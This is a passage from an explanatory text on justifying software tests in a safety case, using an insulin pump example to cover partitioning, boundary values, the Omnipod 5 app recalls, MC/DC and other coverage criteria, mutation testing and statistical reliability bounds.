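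Howden's result means that a safety case cannot justify its tests merely by naming the method that generated them. It also needs an explanation of why the method suits the program being tested. A method can still succeed for a particular program. For the pump, testing all 1,071,875 cases is certain to reveal any excessive dose, provided that the dose depends on nothing else.

### Classes and boundaries

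The usual methods begin by dividing the inputs into classes. In equivalence partitioning, the tester groups inputs that the program should treat alike and tests at least one from each group. The pump's three ranges of sugar level form an obvious partition, and within each range the tester can separate rising, steady and falling levels. Yuan and Kelly list this method and boundary value analysis as ways of designing tests to cover the specification, and they list measures of code coverage separately.

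One test can stand for a whole class of inputs only if the program treats them all alike. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* describes the strict method, which is to prove that if the function is correct for one value in the class, it is correct for all of them, and then to test one value. Few teams have such a proof. They usually take the classes from the specification and assume that the program divides its inputs the same way.

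Boundary value analysis tests values at the edge of each class and just beyond it, where this assumption is most likely to fail. Suppose a programmer writes "14 or above" where the specification has "above 14". A patient whose sugar stays at 14 should get no insulin but would get one unit every ten minutes. Tests at steady levels of 10 and 20 would both pass, and only a test at exactly 14 would reveal the error.

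Outputs have boundaries too. When the sugar level rises by 17, the computed dose is 4 units, which the pump may deliver, but when it rises by 19, the computed dose is 5, which the pump must cut to 4. If the sugar level never rose by more than 17 in any test, the tests would record no dose above maxDose even if the programmer had forgotten the limit.

Sommerville's specification does not define the correct answer at some boundaries. A quarter of a rise of 10 is 2.5, but the document has no rounding rule. Java's standard rounding function gives 3, and Python's gives 2. The rules for the daily limit cover totals above and below 25 but not exactly 25, which patients could easily reach. If someone's sugar stays at 20, the pump gives one unit every ten minutes, and after four hours the next unit brings the total to 25.

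### Unexpected inputs and the Omnipod recalls

Testers also need classes for inputs that should not occur. Suppose a patient's sugar is steady at 12, inside the safe band, and the sensor wrongly reports 0 once. The pump gives no insulin and sounds its alarm. At the next reading, the level appears to have risen from 0 to 12, so the pump delivers 3 units to someone who needs none, unless its self-test has already detected the sensor fault. The pump would pass a test that stopped after the false reading, or a longer one that only compared each dose with maxDose.

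A real dosing product failed on an input that must have seemed ordinary to its users. In 2023 Insulet recalled the Android app that controls its Omnipod 5 insulin pump system because the app's dose calculator ignored a decimal point typed as the first character. FDA's *Insulet Corporation Recalls Omnipod 5 Android App due to a Software Error* explains that a user who entered ".2" to request 0.2 units would see a request for 2 units, and ".20" could become 20. The app could deliver 10 to 100 times the intended dose unless the user noticed the error on the screen before confirming. The FDA put the recall in Class I, its most serious category, and counted 28,919 affected devices in the United States, two reported injuries and no deaths. Insulet released a corrected version in December 2023. Until then, according to FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Omnipod 5 App* (2024), it had told users to type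 a zero before the decimal point.

The FDA names software design as the cause and does not describe Insulet's tests, so we can only infer that the tests missed this class of input. A tester could easily miss it by partitioning doses by size, which puts ".2" and "0.2" in the same class because they are the same number. The app treated them differently because it received characters, not numbers. The partition should have covered the ways of writing a dose as well as the doses themselves.

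A limit on single doses is a weak defence against such an error. A mistaken dose of 20 units would be within the 25-unit maximum of the home-use pump that the FDA reviewed. A test that compared the dose on the screen with the dose the user meant would have caught the error.

A related fault appeared in the iPhone version of the app. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Omnipod 5 Automated Insulin Delivery System* (2025) concerns phones set to a region where people write decimals with a comma. The app did not recognise the comma, so 0.1 units could become 1. The app had about 80,000 active users by then. Typing ".2" in a test would not have revealed this fault, but a team that treated the 2023 error as one of a class of errors involving different ways of writing a decimal would have had a reason to try the comma.

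### Combinations of factors

Some faults appear only when two conditions occur together. A separate FDA record describes another recall of the iPhone app, which Insulet began in September 2025. If a user held down an entry field to magnify it while tapping a single digit, the app entered the digit twice, so a request for 3 units could become 33. Testing the magnifier and the keypad separately would not have revealed the fault.

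The number of combinations grows quickly. Suppose the pump's testers choose four factors with three values each:

- Change in sugar level: none, a rise of 4, or a rise of 24.
- Units already given that day: 0, 12 or 24.
- Battery: full, half full or nearly empty.
- Reservoir: full, half full or nearly empty.

These give 3⁴ = 81 combinations. In pairwise testing, the tester selects a smaller set in which every value of each factor occurs at least once with every value of each other factor. Nine tests are enough here, and fewer would not be, because any two factors have nine pairs of values. Pairwise testing assumes that a failure depends on at most two particular values. If a failure requires three, the nine tests may miss it.

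The method also depends on the values the tester chooses. The pump's two dose limits conflict when a steep rise coincides with a total of 17 to 20 units. This fault involves only two factors, but neither the nine tests nor all 81 can reveal it, because the totals 0, 12 and 24 are all outside that range. A tester who looks only at the daily limit would naturally choose 24. To find the fault, the tester has to notice that the two limits meet at 21 units, where exactly one full dose remains, and also test a total of 20. With that fourth value, pairwise testing needs twelve tests, one of which combines a total of 20 with a rise of 24.

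The table lists nine tests chosen by these methods, with the dose that follows from Sommerville's rules.

| Two earlier readings | Latest reading | Units already given | Dose | Reason for the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 7 | 5 | 0 | 0, with alarm | Just below the safe band |
| 14, 14 | 14 | 0 | 0 | Top of the safe band |
| 15, 15 | 15 | 0 | 1 | Just above the safe band |
| 5, 5 | 24 | 0 | 4 | Computed dose just above the single-dose limit |
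| 12, 12 | 22 | 0 | 2 or 3 | A quarter of the rise is 2.5 |
| 15, 15 | 15 | 24 | Undefined | The total would be exactly 25 |
| 12, 0 | 12 | 0 | 3 | False zero from the sensor |
| 8, 8 | 32 | 20 | 5 | The two dose limits conflict |
| 6, 14 (set at start-up) | 30 | 0 | 4 | First reading after switching on |

The last test confirms the assessor's doubt about false earlier readings. When the user switches the pump on, the software fills in 6 and 14 as the two earlier readings, as if the patient's sugar had been in the safe band. A patient whose sugar has been steady at 30 should get one unit but gets four, because the software calculates a steep rise from these false readings.

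Five of the nine tests raise a question about the specification, and a tester would find all five while filling in the "Dose" column, before running any software. The document includes a warning that its formal rules may contain mistakes and a request that readers report them. The team has to settle such questions before running the tests, because otherwise a program that delivers 5 units in the eighth test will pass or fail depending on which part of the specification the tester checks it against.

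The safety case should record the assumption behind each choice of tests, because that assumption justifies generalising from the tests to the untested cases. For a test at steady 15, the assumption might be that the program treats all steady levels above 14 alike, which a reviewer can check by reading the code. For the pairwise tests, the assumption is that no failure depends on more than two factors at once, which is harder to defend. A team that can't defend it can add tests for combinations of three factors, or run all 1,071,875 cases on the simulator and keep the pairwise tests for the battery and the reservoir.

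## Judging rigour by coverage of the specification and the code

An assessor who asks how rigorous the pump's 400 tests were may get a percentage in reply, such as "they ran 98 per cent of the code". Such a figure comes from a coverage criterion, a rule for which parts of the specification or the code a set of tests must exercise. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, explain to aviation engineers why the industry relies on these figures. They argue that the usual statistical methods of quality control work for physical devices but not for software, and that nobody has found an objective test measure of software quality to replace them, so testers use coverage, which they can at least count.

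### What each criterion requires

Requirement coverage concerns the specification, while the other common criteria, called structural coverage, concern the code. Structural coverage criteria distinguish decisions from conditions. A decision is the whole expression that determines which branch a program takes, and a condition is one of its true-or-false parts. For example, "if the level is falling and is no higher than 14" is one decision with two conditions.

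| Criterion | What the tests must do | A fault they can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement coverage | Test every requirement at least once | The only test of the single-dose limit uses a small rise in sugar, so the limit never comes into play. |
| Statement coverage | Run every statement | The program sets the dose only inside an "if". No test skips the "if", so nobody notices that the pump would then repeat its last dose. |
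| Branch (or decision) coverage | Make every decision come out both true and false | One condition in a decision is wrong, but another condition determines the outcome in every test. |
| Condition coverage | Make every condition both true and false | For "A and B", two tests with one condition true in each are enough. The decision is false both times, so whatever follows a true outcome never runs. |
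| Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) | Show that each condition can change its decision's outcome independently | A bracket is in the wrong place. |
| Multiple-condition coverage | Try every combination of conditions in each decision | A condition contains a wrong number, such as "above 15" for "above 14". |
| Data-flow coverage | Run a path from each place that sets a value to each place that uses it | A conversion formula is wrong only at high sugar levels. |

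Structural coverage measures only the code that exists. If the programmer forgot the single-dose limit, the tests could run every line and every combination of conditions without revealing the omission. Requirement coverage protects against this if the specification includes the limit and a test pushes the dose up to it. A stricter form of requirement coverage therefore counts the classes and boundaries within each requirement.

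### One decision and eight possible tests

Suppose the pump withholds insulin if (A and B) or C, where:

- A means that the sugar level is falling.
- B means that the level is no higher than 14.
- C means that the self-test has found a sensor fault.

A test can be written as three letters, so TTF means that A and B are true and C is false. The table gives the outcome of all eight possible tests for the intended decision and for two faulty versions. The programmer has left out C in one faulty version and put the bracket in the wrong place in the other.

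| Test | Intended: (A and B) or C | C left out: A and B | Bracket misplaced: A and (B or C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTF | withhold | withhold | withhold |
| FTF | allow | allow | allow |
| TFF | allow | allow | allow |
| TFT | withhold | **allow** | withhold |
| FTT | withhold | **allow** | **allow** |
| FFT | withhold | **allow** | **allow** |
| TTT | withhold | withhold | withhold |
| FFF | allow | allow | allow |

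The tests TTF and FTF give branch coverage, because the decision is true in one and false in the other. Both tests would still pass if the programmer had left out C, since C is false in both.

MC/DC needs two more tests. Changing only A between TTF and FTF changes the outcome, which shows that A matters. The same is true of B between TTF and TFF, and of C between TFF and TFT. TFT reveals the missing C, because the program should withhold insulin in that case but the faulty version allows it. According to the software vendor LDRA, a decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 tests for MC/DC, compared with 2ⁿ to test every combination. That is four tests instead of eight for three conditions, and 11 instead of 1,024 for ten.

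The same four tests do not reveal the misplaced bracket. They all pass, and they achieve full MC/DC on the faulty program too. But this pump would allow a dose when the sensor is faulty and the level isn't falling. This is the danger after a false reading of zero, when only the self-test protects the patient. Replacing TFT with FTT gives another set of four tests that satisfies MC/DC for the intended decision, and this set reveals the fault. Two sets of tests can therefore have the same coverage of a decision but find different faults.

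However, a coverage tool would not reveal that C is missing, because it measures coverage of the program, and a program without C contains only the decision "A and B". TTF, FTF and TFF satisfy MC/DC for that decision, and all three pass. The tool would report 100 per cent coverage, and nothing would prompt the tester to try a faulty sensor. Only someone working from the requirement would know that the decision should include C.

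### How aviation guidance uses coverage

The guidance for airborne software deals with this by fixing the order of work. Under DO-178B and its 2011 successor DO-178C, engineers derive tests from the requirements, run them, and then measure which parts of the code the tests exercised. Each gap has several possible explanations:

- The requirement exists, but nobody wrote a good enough test for it. The team adds one.
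- The code does something useful that no requirement mentions. The team adds the requirement, and then a test.
- The code serves no purpose, perhaps because it is left over from an earlier version. The team removes it.
- The code is for another configuration of the product. The team shows that it cannot run in this one.

A tester who closes the gap by writing a test from the code raises the coverage percentage without finding out why the gap was there. If the untested branch in the pump's software were left over from an older sensor, such a test would make unwanted code look required.

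The amount of coverage DO-178B requires depends on how severe the effects of a failure could be. A safety assessment assigns the software a level, with level A for software whose failure could be catastrophic. Statement coverage is required at levels A to C, decision coverage at A and B, and MC/DC only at A. Yuan and Kelly write that DO-178B "mandates the use of MC/DC", without saying that this applies only at level A. They also write that engineers design tests to achieve structural coverage, whereas in DO-178B engineers design tests from the requirements and then use structural coverage to check those tests.

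The restriction matters to developers because MC/DC has a reputation for being expensive. Hayhurst and Veerhusen, in *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, cite an industry survey in which many developers called the requirement difficult and its cost exorbitant. They attribute part of the difficulty to how little had been written about meeting it.

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 and the 2018 edition of ISO 26262, which is for road vehicles, grade coverage in a similar way but phrase it as recommendations. Both recommend MC/DC at their three lower safety integrity levels and highly recommend it at the highest, which is level 4 in IEC 61508 and level D in ISO 26262. A developer may use another method but has to justify the choice. None of these standards was written for insulin pumps, so a pump team that borrows a criterion has to say why it suits the pump.

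### Whether coverage predicts fault detection

If coverage measures rigour, test suites with higher coverage should find more faults. *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014) is the best-known challenge to this. Inozemtseva and Holmes drew 31,000 random sets of tests from the developers' tests for five large Java programs, the biggest with 724,000 lines, and measured how many artificial faults each set detected.

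When test sets of different sizes were compared together, the rank correlation between coverage and the share of all artificial faults detected was between 0.79 and 0.95, where 1 would mean that ranking the sets by coverage also ranks them perfectly by faults found. But bigger sets have more coverage and also find more faults, and the correlation always fell when only sets of the same size were compared. For the date library Joda Time, it fell from at least 0.80 to about zero, and for Apache POI it fell from 0.94 to somewhere between 0.46 and 0.85. The stricter coverage criteria were hardly more informative than statement coverage.

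Inozemtseva and Holmes suggest that the MC/DC requirement in DO-178B may therefore add expense without improving quality. Their data are too limited to show this. They measured a related criterion that requires every combination of conditions, rather than MC/DC itself, and even the developers' complete tests achieved at most 70 per cent of it. Some earlier studies had found that coverage starts to matter only when it is very high. Inozemtseva and Holmes reply that an effect which appears only above 90 per cent is of no use to most developers. That is fair, but developers of level A software have to reach full MC/DC.

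*The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation* (Gay, Staats and colleagues, 2015) is more worrying for a pump team. The researchers studied four avionics systems, a NASA docking system and two parts of an infusion pump, one that manages prescriptions and one that handles alarms. They used a tool to generate tests that would satisfy a coverage criterion, and compared these with the same number of random tests. On the avionics systems, when testers could see only the system's outputs, the tests generated for condition coverage, decision coverage and MC/DC found up to 40.6 per cent fewer faults than the random tests. On the docking system and the infusion pump, the generated tests did as well as random tests or better, but still generally found less than half of the artificial faults. On real faults from the infusion pump, the generated tests did up to 93.4 per cent worse than random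 tests.

This is partly because a condition can change a decision without changing anything that a tester sees. For example, a tool might show that the sensor-fault condition changes the pump's decision to withhold insulin in a test where the dose would have been zero anyway. Gay and colleagues also tried a stricter criterion, Observable MC/DC, which requires each condition's effect to reach a point where the test oracle (whatever determines whether an output is correct) can detect it. Tests generated for this criterion generally found at least as many faults as random tests.

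Coverage was more useful as a supplement to another way of choosing tests. When the researchers generated random tests and then kept a subset that preserved the coverage, the subset sometimes found more faults than an equally large random set, by up to about 13 per cent. They also cite an evaluation by Arnaud Dupuy and the safety-case sceptic Nancy Leveson, which found that MC/DC improved a set of tests when engineers used it to supplement functional testing, which is its role in DO-178B.

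Holmes later co-wrote a criticism of the method of his own 2014 study. In *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, Chen, Gopinath, Holmes and colleagues (2020) object that no tester sets out to write exactly thirty tests at random. Testers write tests to exercise something, and the number of tests follows from that. Holding the number fixed removes much of the effect of coverage along with the effect of size.

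One study took 231 real faults from Java programs and picked tests one at a time from those the developers had written, keeping a test only if it added coverage. Until coverage was complete, this found faults more often than picking the same number of tests at random. But when the researchers reduced a set that detected a fault to a smaller set with the same coverage, the smaller set often missed the fault. Coverage was therefore a good guide for adding tests but a poor one for removing them.

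These results conflict less than their titles suggest. The developers' tests already checked something a person cared about, and coverage helped to choose among them. The tool in the 2015 study searched only for coverage, and found the inputs that achieved it with the least effort.

The newest studies concern tests written by large language models, which make high coverage easy to achieve. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026), nearly all the test sets came close to 100 per cent line coverage but varied in how many artificial faults they detected, and the correlation between coverage and faults detected was only 0.11. When every set scores close to the maximum, an assessor can't use coverage to tell good sets from bad ones.

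Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, had 11 models write 101,123 tests for 318 Java methods that had once contained a real bug. When the models were given the corrected code, those whose tests had higher branch coverage also caught more of the original bugs, with a correlation of 0.86. That figure rests on only 13 points, one for each model setting, and among the tests of a single model the correlation was typically below 0.2. When the models were given the buggy code, coverage was almost no guide to how many bugs the tests caught. For example, one method for comparing two pieces of text wrongly reported a difference if the program stored them in different ways, and a model given this method wrote a test that expected the wrong answer.

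A pump team could make the same mistake with or without a language model. The expected results have to come from the specification. If a tester works out expected doses by reading a program with no single-dose limit, they will expect 5 units when the sugar level rises by 20, and the test will pass despite the missing limit.

There is less evidence on specification coverage. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026) treats a written instruction to a language model as the specification of a small program and measures how much of it the tests exercise. With three tests per program, the estimated chance of detecting a fault was 7 to 39 percentage points higher with full coverage of the instruction than with none, depending on the case. The benefit shrank as the number of tests grew.

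All of this evidence concerns faults that researchers knew about or had planted. *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026) reports a study by Pavneet Kochhar and colleagues of 100 open-source Java projects, which found no significant correlation between coverage and bugs discovered after release. Popular projects probably attract both more tests and more bug reports, so the result is weak evidence that coverage is useless. But it also doesn't help a safety case argue from a coverage figure to a claim about how the software will behave in use.

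Defenders of coverage can accept nearly all of these findings. If no test runs the branch that handles a sensor fault, no test can reveal a wrong instruction inside it, whatever the correlations are. Inozemtseva and Holmes agree that low coverage may indicate inadequate tests and that coverage helps find neglected parts of a program. On this view, full coverage removes one reason to reject the tests, but the team still needs a reason to accept them. The defence is sound, but it weakens once coverage becomes a target, because a team under pressure can reach the target with tests that check very little.

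### Mutation testing

Coverage stays the same if somebody deletes every check from the tests and leaves only the inputs. Mutation testing measures whether the tests detect faults. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as a different constant or a missing line. It then runs the tests on each mutant. If at least one test fails, the tests have killed the mutant. The artificial faults in the studies above were mutants.

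Suppose the pump's single-dose limit is the line "if dose > 4 then dose = 4". Three possible mutants are:

- The tool deletes the line. Any test with a computed dose above 4 kills this mutant.
- The tool changes "> 4" to "> 5". Only a test with a computed dose of exactly 5 kills it. Tests with computed doses of 2 and 7 would give full branch coverage of the line and leave this mutant alive.
- The tool changes "> 4" to "≥ 4". No test can kill this one, because replacing a dose of 4 with a dose of 4 changes nothing. Such a mutant is called equivalent.

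The mutation score is the share of non-equivalent mutants that the tests kill. If the tool makes 200 mutants of the pump's software, 10 are equivalent and the tests kill 171, then the score is:

171 / (200 − 10) = 0.90, or 90 per cent.

The 19 survivors are more useful than the score, because each is a specific fault that the program could contain without failing any test.

The score depends on which mutants count as equivalent, and no general procedure can settle that, for the same reason that underlies Howden's result on choosing tests. Somebody has to inspect the surviving mutants, and may be tempted to call the awkward ones equivalent. Inozemtseva and Holmes avoided the inspection by treating every mutant that the developers' full set of tests missed as equivalent. For Apache POI, those tests killed 17,935 of 27,565 mutants, which is a score of 100 per cent on their assumption and 65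 per cent if none of the survivors is equivalent. The assumption was convenient for comparing subsets of the tests, but in a safety case it would give the full set a perfect score however many mutants it missed.

Mutants are also only stand-ins for real faults. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?*, studied 357 real faults in Java programs. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, mutant detection correlated moderately to strongly with real fault detection, and more strongly than statement coverage did. But in 2018 Mike Papadakis and colleagues found that the correlation almost disappeared among test sets of the same size.

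Chen and colleagues attribute much of that disappearance to arithmetic. One of the faults had 6,068 tests available, of which 23 detected it. A random tenth of the tests has a probability of about 0.9²³, or 0.09, of missing all 23, so about 91 per cent of such sets detect the fault. When nearly every set detects the fault, the results vary too little to correlate strongly with anything, and the highest correlation possible here is about 0.56. In their own comparison, choosing tests by coverage until coverage was complete, and then by mutants, worked best.

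Like structural coverage, mutation testing considers only code that exists. If the programmer forgot the single-dose limit, there is no line to mutate. Mutation testing also assumes that the tests pass on the original program, so it cannot measure how well they expose a bug that the program already has, as Zhao and colleagues point out. It also takes many runs, up to 80,000 for 400 tests on 200 mutants. A simulator doing a thousand runs a second would finish in 80 seconds, but one real pump, at twenty minutes a run, would need about three years.

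### Writing an answer that a reviewer can check

The statement "We achieved 100 per cent MC/DC" leaves out where the tests came from, which version of the software they ran on and what the figure is supposed to prove. *Nothing is Certain but Doubt and Tests* (McDermid, 2014) gives a fuller argument in Toulmin's terms. The claim is that the software meets all its safety requirements, and the evidence is requirements testing and MC/DC. The warrant is that the tests show the requirements are met "under all path conditions". The claim is qualified in two ways, because more complex data dependencies might still cause problems, as might run-time errors such as division by zero. A further argument could address each qualification. For run-time errors, the team could review the code against a coding standard or use a static analysis tool.

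The layout is useful, but the warrant is too strong. The misplaced bracket survived four tests with full MC/DC, so MC/DC doesn't show that a requirement holds under every combination of conditions, let alone on every path. A pump team could keep the layout and claim less. Here is such an answer, with invented figures:

| Part of the answer | What the pump team writes | How a reviewer can check it |
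|---|---|---|
| Origin of the tests | We derived all 400 tests and their expected doses from the specification before measuring coverage. | Compare the dates of the test files and the coverage report. Recalculate a few doses by hand. |
| Requirement coverage | Each of the 31 safety requirements has a test at every boundary. | Pick a requirement and look up its tests. |
| Structural coverage | On version 3.2, the tests achieve MC/DC for 58 of 60 decisions. | Pick a condition and ask for the two tests that show its effect. |
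| Gaps | One decision handles a memory fault that we cannot trigger on the rig, so two engineers reviewed it. The other belongs to an old sensor, and we will remove it. | Read the review. Ask for a new coverage report after the removal. |
| Mutation score | The tests kill 171 of 190 non-equivalent mutants. We list the 19 survivors and the 10 we judged equivalent. | Try to write a test that kills one of the 10. |
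| Reason for generalising | A fault in the dose logic would probably change the result of at least one test, because the tests reach every boundary and kill most mutants. | Propose a fault that would change none of them. |
| Qualification | The tests do not try every combination of conditions. | Ask which decisions control a dose, and how many combinations they have. |

The last two rows give the assessor specific points to question. The assessor might raise the misplaced bracket, and the team could respond by running all eight combinations for that decision, which requires four more tests. The assessor might also ask where the 19 surviving mutants are. If 15 of them change the wording on the display and four change the dose calculation, those four matter more than the 90 per cent score, and the team should write tests that kill them before relying on the score.

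## Working out what a run of passed tests supports

A team can also judge how rigorous its testing was by counting the passed tests and calculating which failure rates they rule out, since coverage and mutation scores do not estimate how often the pump will give an excessive dose in use.

The unit for such a calculation is the demand, an occasion when the system has to do its job. For the pump, each reading is a demand, because the controller must then command a safe dose or no dose. One reading every ten minutes makes 144 demands a day.

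### The bound for tests without a failure

Suppose that every demand has the same probability p of producing an excessive dose, and the outcome of one demand does not affect another. A single test then passes with probability 1 − p, and n tests all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Butler and Finelli (1993) start from the same model in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*.

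The higher p is, the less likely an unbroken run of passes becomes. To get a bound at 95 per cent confidence, we find the value of p at which n passes in a row would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 400 tests, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/400), or about 0.0075. A pump with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of passing all 400. The approximation 3/n also gives 0.0075.

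A rate of 0.0075 sounds small, but over 144 readings a day it amounts to about one excessive dose a day. Ruling out lower rates takes many more tests:

| Failure rate per demand | Excessive doses from the pump | Passes needed at 95% confidence | Passes needed at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | three every two days | 299 | 459 |
| 0.001 | one a week | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.0001 | one every ten weeks | 29,956 | 46,050 |

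These numbers hold only if no test fails. If one test fails, the team would need about 4,700 tests instead of 2,995 to support a failure rate of 0.001 at 95 per cent confidence.

The 95 per cent is easy to misread. It does not mean that the pump has a 95 per cent chance of being better than the bound, because that chance also depends on what we believed about the pump before the tests. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, prefer a Bayesian calculation, which starts from a stated prior belief and gives a probability for the event people care about. They consider an observer who begins with a particular kind of "complete ignorance" about the failure rate and watches a system run for a time t₀ without failing. For this observer, the probability that it will run for a further time t without failing is:

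t₀ / (t₀ + t)

For an observer with no other information, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of surviving another 1,000. The pump in Yuan and Kelly's validation example, with 1,000 person-hours of safe operation, would therefore have an even chance of running for another six weeks without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini add that Bayesian and classical results generally agree to within a factor of ten, unless the observer starts with very strong beliefs.

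### When the calculation applies

The testers must draw their tests at random from the operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input or situation occurs in real use. The probability p applies to a system in a particular environment, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no way to convert a figure measured in one environment into a figure for another. For example, a tester who picks cases evenly would meet the conflict between the pump's two dose limits about once in 200 tests, far more often than patients with working sensors would.

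Hand-picked boundary tests do not meet this condition. Suppose the software gives an excessive dose only when the sugar level is steady at 20. Tests at 14, 15 and 35 will pass however often the team repeats them, but a patient whose level stays at 20 will get an excessive dose every ten minutes. So if the 400 tests were boundary tests, they do not support the figure of 0.0075 or any other failure rate.

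A team that quotes the bound must also answer the critical questions of validation testing. A reviewer can ask where the operational profile came from, which patients it describes and whether it includes battery changes, meals and faulty sensors. These questions don't arise if the team claims only that the software passed at every boundary in the specification.

The tests must also be independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, consider independence reasonable for a system that rarely has to act and returns to the same state each time. The pump is different, because each dose depends on three readings, two of which carry over to the next demand. Four hundred consecutive readings from one patient cover less than three days and may all come from the same uneventful period. Failures can also cluster, for instance because the first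 one corrupts the software's memory.

In some of Salako and Zhao's scenarios where failures can cluster, a system that never fails in testing warrants less confidence than one that fails a few times. A good system would produce an unbroken run of passes, but so could a bad system whose failures come in rare, long clusters. A single failure with passes on either side is evidence against long clusters.

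The system must stay the same throughout testing. If the 300th test fails and the team repairs the fault, the next 100 passes support a bound of only 0.03, because they are the only tests of the repaired program. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault of any severity, and see no way to gain confidence in the repair except to run the software for a long time afterwards. Finally, the test oracle has to catch every failure, because if it misses an excessive dose, the calculation counts that test as a pass.

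### Which rival explanations the passes rule out

A reviewer may want to know how strongly 400 passes favour the claim that the pump has no fault of this kind. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, argue that evidence must discriminate between a claim and its negation, the counterclaim. Evidence that is equally likely whether the claim is true or false has no weight. One measure of this strength is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if a rival claim is true. I. J. Good used the logarithm of this ratio to measure the weight of evidence, an idea that goes back to his wartime codebreaking with Alan Turing.

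If the pump's software is fault-free, it will certainly pass all 400 tests. If it fails once in 100 demands, it will pass them all with probability 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 0.018. The passes therefore favour the fault-free hypothesis by 1/0.018, or about 56 to 1. The ratio is only 1.04 if the alternative is that the software fails once in 10,000 demands.

Many other confirmation measures exist. The Kemeny–Oppenheim measure divides the difference between the two probabilities by their sum, so useless evidence scores 0 and the strongest possible evidence scores 1.

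| Rival hypothesis | Chance that it passes all 400 tests | Likelihood ratio | Kemeny–Oppenheim measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One failure in 100 demands | 1.8% | 56 | 0.96 |
| One failure in 1,000 demands | 67% | 1.5 | 0.20 |
| One failure in 10,000 demands | 96% | 1.04 | 0.02 |

The same 400 passes are strong evidence against one rival and almost worthless against another, because their weight depends on how often the fault would show up. The counterclaim "the software is faulty" is too vague to be useful unless it specifies that rate. It would take about 40,200 passes to get a ratio of 56 against the rival in the table whose fault shows up least often.

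The final probability can be high even when the evidence is weak. Suppose a team is 90 per cent sure that the software is fault-free, and thinks that otherwise it fails once in 10,000 demands. After 400 passes, the team should be 90.4 per cent sure. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend comparing the probabilities before and after the evidence. One measure they use, due to John Maynard Keynes, is the logarithm of the ratio of the later probability to the earlier one, which is close to zero here.

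Likelihood ratios can also measure the evidence from hand-picked tests, which the zero-failure bound cannot. A single test with 20 units already given and a jump from 8 to 32 will fail if the two dose limits conflict. Passing it rules that fault out, whereas 400 cases picked evenly would have up to a 14 per cent chance of missing it, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 7. The hand-picked test is better evidence against the fault its author had in mind, but random tests are better for faults that nobody thought of, provided those faults cause failures often enough.

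In most cases, Bloomfield and Rushby want engineers to make rough judgements such as low, medium and high instead of calculating such measures. Making these judgements still requires the writer to consider a rival explanation. In the pump's case, though, the arithmetic is easy, and a reviewer who skipped it would be unlikely to guess that the weight could fall from 56 to 1.04.

### Why testing alone cannot show very low failure rates

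Some systems need a failure rate far below 0.0001 per demand. Aviation regulators want catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the life of all aeroplanes of a given type. Bloomfield and Rushby put that life at 100 million to a billion flights, averaging about 90 minutes, which means a failure rate no worse than about 10⁻⁹ per hour. An observer with no other information would need to see a billion hours of failure-free testing to have even 50 per cent confidence that the next billion hours will be free of failure. That is about 115,000 years of testing, or more than a century with 1,000 copies running at once.

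The target is not absurdly strict, because Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. Butler and Finelli use a stricter target, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight. A system that just met it would run for an average of 1,141,550 years before failing. With 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would take 114 years on average.

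A developer could instead repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an experimental program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after one repair to 0.00077 after six. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to meet the ten-hour target at ten inputs a second, and finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so the remaining ones are harder to find and removing them helps less. They cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

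Another idea is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and use the majority output. If two versions each fail once in 1,000 demands and their failures are independent, both will fail on the same demand only once in a million. But experiments found a much smaller benefit, because teams make similar mistakes and an input that is difficult for one version is likely to be difficult for the other. Measuring how often the versions fail together takes as much testing as measuring the reliability of the whole system.

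Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that testers can run quickly, and the pump's software is one. Suppose the target is no more than one excessive dose in ten years, or one in 525,600 demands. Showing this at 95 per cent confidence takes about 1.57 million passes, which a simulator running a thousand cases a second could finish in 26 minutes. Even at Butler and Finelli's ten-hour target, the first failure would take an average of only 1.9 years to appear. They warn, however, that slow systems usually need longer for each input and that checking the answers also takes time.

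For the dose calculation alone, the team would do better to run every case. Random tests are more useful for the whole pump, where nobody can list every case, but the simulator cannot help there. To support the ten-year target for physical pumps, the team would need a total of about 30 years of running without a failure, such as 30 pumps running for one year each.

### Starting with confidence that the software has no faults

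Aircraft fly safely even though nobody tests them for 115,000 years. Bloomfield and Rushby's explanation is that the way engineers designed and checked a system already gives them reasons to believe it has few or no critical faults. A probability can express this prior confidence.

Their simplest calculation, in Bloomfield and Rushby's longer report on confidence, uses the fact that a fault-free system cannot fail. The probability of failure on a demand is therefore:

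P(failure) = P(failure if faulty) × P(faulty)

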